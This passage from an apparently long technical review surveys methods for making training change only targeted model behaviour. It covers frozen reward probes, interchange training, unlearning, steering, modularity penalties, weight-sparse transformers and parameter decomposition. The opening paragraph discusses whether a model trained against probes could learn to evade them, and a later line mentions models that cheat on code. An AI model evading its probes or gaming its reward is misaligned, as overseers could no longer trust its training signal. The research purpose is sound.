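Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't alter the activations that a given text produces there. They found that the model learned to correct claims more easily than to evade the probes, but caution that this might change with more training. Gemini's search-based checks, which weren't part of the reward during training, confirmed that false claims became rarer. However, Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes, so the checks could miss any errors that Gemini and the probes share.

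Freezing the probe also makes the reward depend only on the text the model writes, as it does when any other model acts as a judge. By the definition used here, this is outcome-based training with a scorer that uses more information. It doesn't require the trained model's own activations to change in any particular way.

IIT supports a different reply, that some measurements are much closer to the intended change than others. In the digit task, rewarding the network for containing the right information left its interchange accuracy at 20.5%, no better than ordinary training. Rewarding it for responding correctly to swaps raised this to 94.9%. If the developer wants a certain variable to control the output, the swap loss measures exactly that, at least for the inputs and swaps in the training data. RMU's loss measures whether activations are scrambled, but the developer wants the knowledge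 to be gone. The knowledge returned after fine-tuning, which suggests that the objection is right about RMU.

CAFT and preventative steering avoid the usual form of the objection because they compute the loss only from the model's outputs. The intervention changes which weights can reduce that loss, or how much error is left for the weights to correct. Success depends on whether the chosen direction matches the trait.

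Developers can also test the finished model with evaluations that weren't used in training. These have to cover more than the target trait and general ability. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, even where refusals changed drastically. A single safety test wouldn't have been enough either. In the 14-billion-parameter model, steering against sycophancy left compliance on HarmBench at 48%, lowered the score for harmful answers on a second test from 67% to 61%, and raised compliance with unsafe requests on a third from 42% to 59%.

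## Building networks with separable components

Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning mostly did less damage in models with less shared structure, but they used labelled data to produce those models. Other researchers have tried to produce separate parts without labels, or to find better units in existing networks.

### Goals that change in a modular way

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that a changing goal could produce separate parts. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design logic circuits with four inputs. Chen and Murata, in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, give the two goals:

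$$G_1=(X\ \mathrm{XOR}\ Y)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (Z\ \mathrm{XOR}\ W),\qquad G_2=(X\ \mathrm{XOR}\ Y)\ \mathrm{OR}\ (Z\ \mathrm{XOR}\ W)$$

Both goals need the same two XORs but combine them differently. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between the goals, the circuits evolved a module for each XOR. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal didn't become modular. The same thing happened with small neural networks that had to recognise objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel picture, where the goal switched between detecting objects on both sides and detecting one on either side.

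The outcome didn't produce this alone, because the score also penalized using too many components. Randomly changing goals didn't seem to be enough either.

A modular circuit may recover faster than its competitors after a switch because it adapts by changing only the part that combines the two XORs. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of this process simple enough to solve exactly, and suggests why changing goals can also make evolution much faster.

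Gradient descent can also separate parts, as in a small linear network with outputs $y_1=ax_1+bx_2$ and $y_2=cx_1+dx_2$ and all four weights starting at zero. The first goal is to map the input $(1,1)$ to the output $(1,1)$. Training raises every weight to 0.5, so each output depends on both inputs. The second goal is to map $(1,-1)$ to $(1,-1)$. Training then raises $a$ and $d$ to 1 and lowers $b$ and $c$ to 0, which separates the network into two independent halves. These weights also satisfy the first goal, so they stay the same if training switches back to it.

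In this example, though, switching is unnecessary, because the two inputs together determine the weights and training on both goals at once gives the same result. Kashtan and Alon's goals require different outputs for the same inputs, so no fixed circuit can satisfy both. Evolution can then select for circuits that adapt quickly. Ordinary gradient descent trains only one network, so there are no competing networks to select from. After a switch, it changes every weight that affects the error, including those in the two XORs.

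Chen and Murata (2020), in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, tried the idea with backpropagation. They trained an image classifier on small photographs, alternating between recognising aeroplanes and recognising trucks after every pass through the data. They measured modularity by dividing the network's channels into groups and taking the share of connection strength inside the groups, minus the share expected by chance. In the run they describe in most detail, the score was 0.204 with alternating tasks and 0.187 with the aeroplane task alone. Untrained networks averaged 0.142, so training on a single task accounted for most of the increase.

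The switching network was less accurate on its own questions but learned to recognise ships and cats faster. However, it had two other advantages: it had already seen labels for two categories, and the researchers shrank its weights by 1% at each switch. They report that shrinking alone also increased modularity, but by less than shrinking and switching together. The result is weak evidence for Kashtan and Alon's idea, partly because recognising aeroplanes and recognising trucks don't divide into the same clear sub-problems. The schedule also matters, since in Chen and Murata's related experiments with up to ten questions, a network that switched only every 100 passes was slower to relearn aeroplanes once it had more than six questions.

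Gradient descent produces clearer modules when the network has gates. Sandbrink and Bauer (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained weights and gates together on tasks that alternated in blocks. In the simplest network of this kind, the output is

$$y=(c_1W_1+c_2W_2)\,x$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their gates. The gates learned faster than the weights, could not go below zero and had limited total activity. Each set of weights came to specialise in a task or part of one, and the gates learned to switch between them.

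The gradient for $W_2$ is proportional to $c_2$, so a closed gate protects $W_2$ from updates while the network trains on the other task. This has the same effect as a mask in gradient routing, but the network learns when to apply it. The researchers still had to supply the gates and the separate sets of weights. They worked mainly with linear networks but also used a nonlinear one that switched between two tasks.

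### Penalties on connections

Penalizing connections can also encourage separation. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes how Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the eight-pixel task. Selecting for performance alone produced networks that weren't modular and were slow to adapt, but adding a pressure to use fewer connections produced modular ones.

In gradient-based training, the usual equivalent is a penalty on the size of the weights, and the form of the penalty affects whether neurons share a computation. Suppose a model computes $f=ax_1+bx_2$, the target is 2, and the two neurons' activations are $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.8$. Among weights that reach the target, an L2 penalty, $a^2+b^2$, is lowest when both neurons contribute, at about $a=1.22$ and $b=0.98$. An L1 penalty, $|a|+|b|$, is lowest at $a=2$ and $b=0$, because the first neuron gives more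 output for the same weight. But if both activations are 1, all nonnegative weights that sum to 2 have the same L1 penalty, so the penalty does not favor separation over sharing.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested such penalties on a network with three hidden layers that learned five calculations at once, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a^2$. After training, they silenced each weight separately to find the quarter of weights in each matrix that mattered most for each calculation. For each calculation, they then silenced all the other weights. When the network had been trained with an L1 penalty, the remaining weights still did that calculation well but did worse on the others.

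The separation was strongest near the output. The researchers scored how exclusively each layer's important weights served a single calculation. At a fairly strong L1 penalty, the median score in the deepest of the three layers was 0.88, compared with 0.28 without a penalty. The first layer remained largely shared between calculations. An L2 penalty produced larger groups of weights, less specialisation in the deeper layers and lower accuracy when the researchers kept only one group.

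This network had separate outputs for each calculation, which probably made it easier to separate the last layers. A language model, by contrast, uses the same output tokens for honest code and for cheating. Unless the developer froze the shared first layer, a training step on one calculation would change that layer and could affect the other four calculations.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian tested their groups by silencing weights and by recombining them without retraining, which doesn't measure what happens when training changes one group. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a useful further check, a method that learns which weights a subtask needs while keeping the weights frozen. Researchers can then remove exactly those weights and see whether the rest of the network fails at that subtask but still performs the other one. A developer who wants to delete a behaviour needs the network to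 keep performing its other tasks.

Penalties can also separate components in reinforcement learning if they are not too strong. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), agents in simple navigation tasks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the penalty increased. When it increased much further, the agents began to rely only on information about the goal, and then their reward collapsed.

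### Neurons that respond to one class

A developer might try to separate a network's functions by giving each neuron a single job. Leavitt and Morcos tested a version of this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by changing how strongly individual neurons in image classifiers preferred one class of image. For each neuron, the selectivity index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

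where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The researchers added the average index to the loss, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that could either reward selectivity or penalise it.

Rewarding selectivity made the classifiers less accurate. Penalising it often did little harm, and improved the accuracy of the ResNet18 network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Good performance therefore does not require selective neurons, although ordinary training produces some.

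This is a drawback of assigning one neuron to each class, but not necessarily of separation in general. Two behaviours can use the same neurons along perpendicular directions without interfering. Conversely, a neuron that fires only for cats can depend on early layers used for every class, so training it by changing those layers would still affect the other classes.

### Weight-sparse transformers

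In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections within language models much more strictly. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every optimiser step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

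They then looked for the circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. For several circuits, the researchers also removed the circuit's parts and left the rest of the model intact, which badly damaged performance on that circuit's task.

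That is good evidence that these few parts matter, but it doesn't show that they do only one job. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Changing a neuron's incoming weights could therefore also affect computations outside the circuit that use its output. For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work.

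*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial share of individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. But because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as the paper notes, a weight that can be explained isn't necessarily safe to change.

Gao and colleagues removed circuits but didn't train one circuit and measure the effect on the other tasks. Their training rule would complicate such a test. Each matrix keeps a fixed number of nonzero weights, so a connection that grows from zero replaces the smallest existing one. Training one behaviour could therefore remove a weight that another behaviour needs, even if the two share no weights. Freezing the pattern of zeros would prevent this, but it would also prevent the model from forming new connections.

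The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

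They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In early tests, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small learned maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's activation representing quotation mark type and used the maps to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This method changes the dense model's activations on a particular prompt without changing its weights.

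### Splitting the weights of a trained model

Parameter decomposition looks for separable parts in an ordinary trained network. Since training changes parameters, parts made of parameters may suit a developer better than neurons or directions in activation space. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's parameters as a sum of vectors:

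$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

Each $P_c$ can involve any of the network's weights, and different components can share weights. Any network's weights can be split into such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a way to choose a useful one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the components should add up to the original network, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each component should be simple.

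The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input. It runs the network again with only those components and trains them to reproduce the original output. This is expensive because each component is as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

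$$W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^T$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes its output along $u_c$. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features in superposition can each have their own subcomponent.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended SPD to a complete, though small, language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains a second network to predict how much each subcomponent matters at each token. The prediction $g_c$ runs from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). VPD then weakens the subcomponents and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same:

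$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^T,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le1$$

An essential subcomponent must stay at full strength, while an unnecessary one can take any strength from 0 to 1. SPD picks these strengths at random. VPD also uses an adversary that searches for the combination that damages the output most. Other loss terms penalize high predicted importances and subcomponents that matter on many tokens.

The output has to stay the same whichever combination of unnecessary subcomponents is removed, because removing them all together is too easy a test. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A decomposition could also pass the easy test by inventing a separate component for every training example, which would make it a lookup table with no information about how the network works.

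The researchers decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its token embeddings. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, and an average token needs 205 of them. In the attention layers, a subcomponent typically spans several heads. The decomposition is only approximate, and the last column of the table measures the error by giving the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the decomposed model.

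| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The adversary can do far more damage than random weakening. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. So weakening certain combinations of subcomponents can ruin the output even when those subcomponents look unnecessary on that input. The researchers don't think a decomposition has to withstand every attack, since an adversary can exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

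Some subcomponents have quite specific effects. When the model should close an angle bracket, it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents reduces this to 0.046 and shifts probability to other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis. Removing only one of the two reduces it to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which one is removed.

### Editing one subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they could change one part without affecting the rest. They chose a subcomponent that activates on the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction $u_c$ with one that strongly promotes the letter "o", to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This is difficult because colons also appear in ordinary text, where the model's predictions shouldn't change.

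For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. The loss rewarded predicting "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the predictions on the 20 tokens before and after it. The researchers then compared how much each method changed other predictions for a given probability of "o":

| Adapter trained on | Side effects near emoticons, compared with the manual edit | Side effects in other text, compared with the manual edit |
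|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

With enough examples, training on outputs was more selective than editing a part the researchers had identified. They call the experiment preliminary and say they cherry-picked emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the training examples.

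The researchers suggest that the edit's side effects may come partly from the layer between the edited matrix and the output. Another possible cause is that a subcomponent can be active without being important. Suppose the edited subcomponent has an activation of 1 on emoticons and 0.05 on some other text, where its original output made no difference. Replacing that output with a strong push towards "o" also adds 5% of the push on the other text, which may be enough to change the prediction there.

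The coupling formula gives the same condition for training. If a developer trains only $u_c$ and freezes everything else, the coupling between two inputs is

$$K_c(x',x)=(v_c\cdot h)(v_c\cdot h')(s\cdot s')$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are what the matrix reads on the two inputs, and $s$ and $s'$ are the gradients of the two outputs with respect to what it writes. A step on $x$ can't affect $x'$ if the subcomponent is completely inactive there. But VPD selects for low importance, which depends on the current write direction, and training changes that direction.

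Bushnaq and colleagues edited the subcomponent by hand instead of training it. A fairer comparison with the adapters would train only $u_c$, on the same examples and with the same penalty on side effects. One could also look for parts that match the training signal more closely. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, L3D, which finds directions in parameter space by reconstructing the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights. Each gradient is then a combination of only a few of these directions, which is closer to what a developer needs to predict the direction of a training step.
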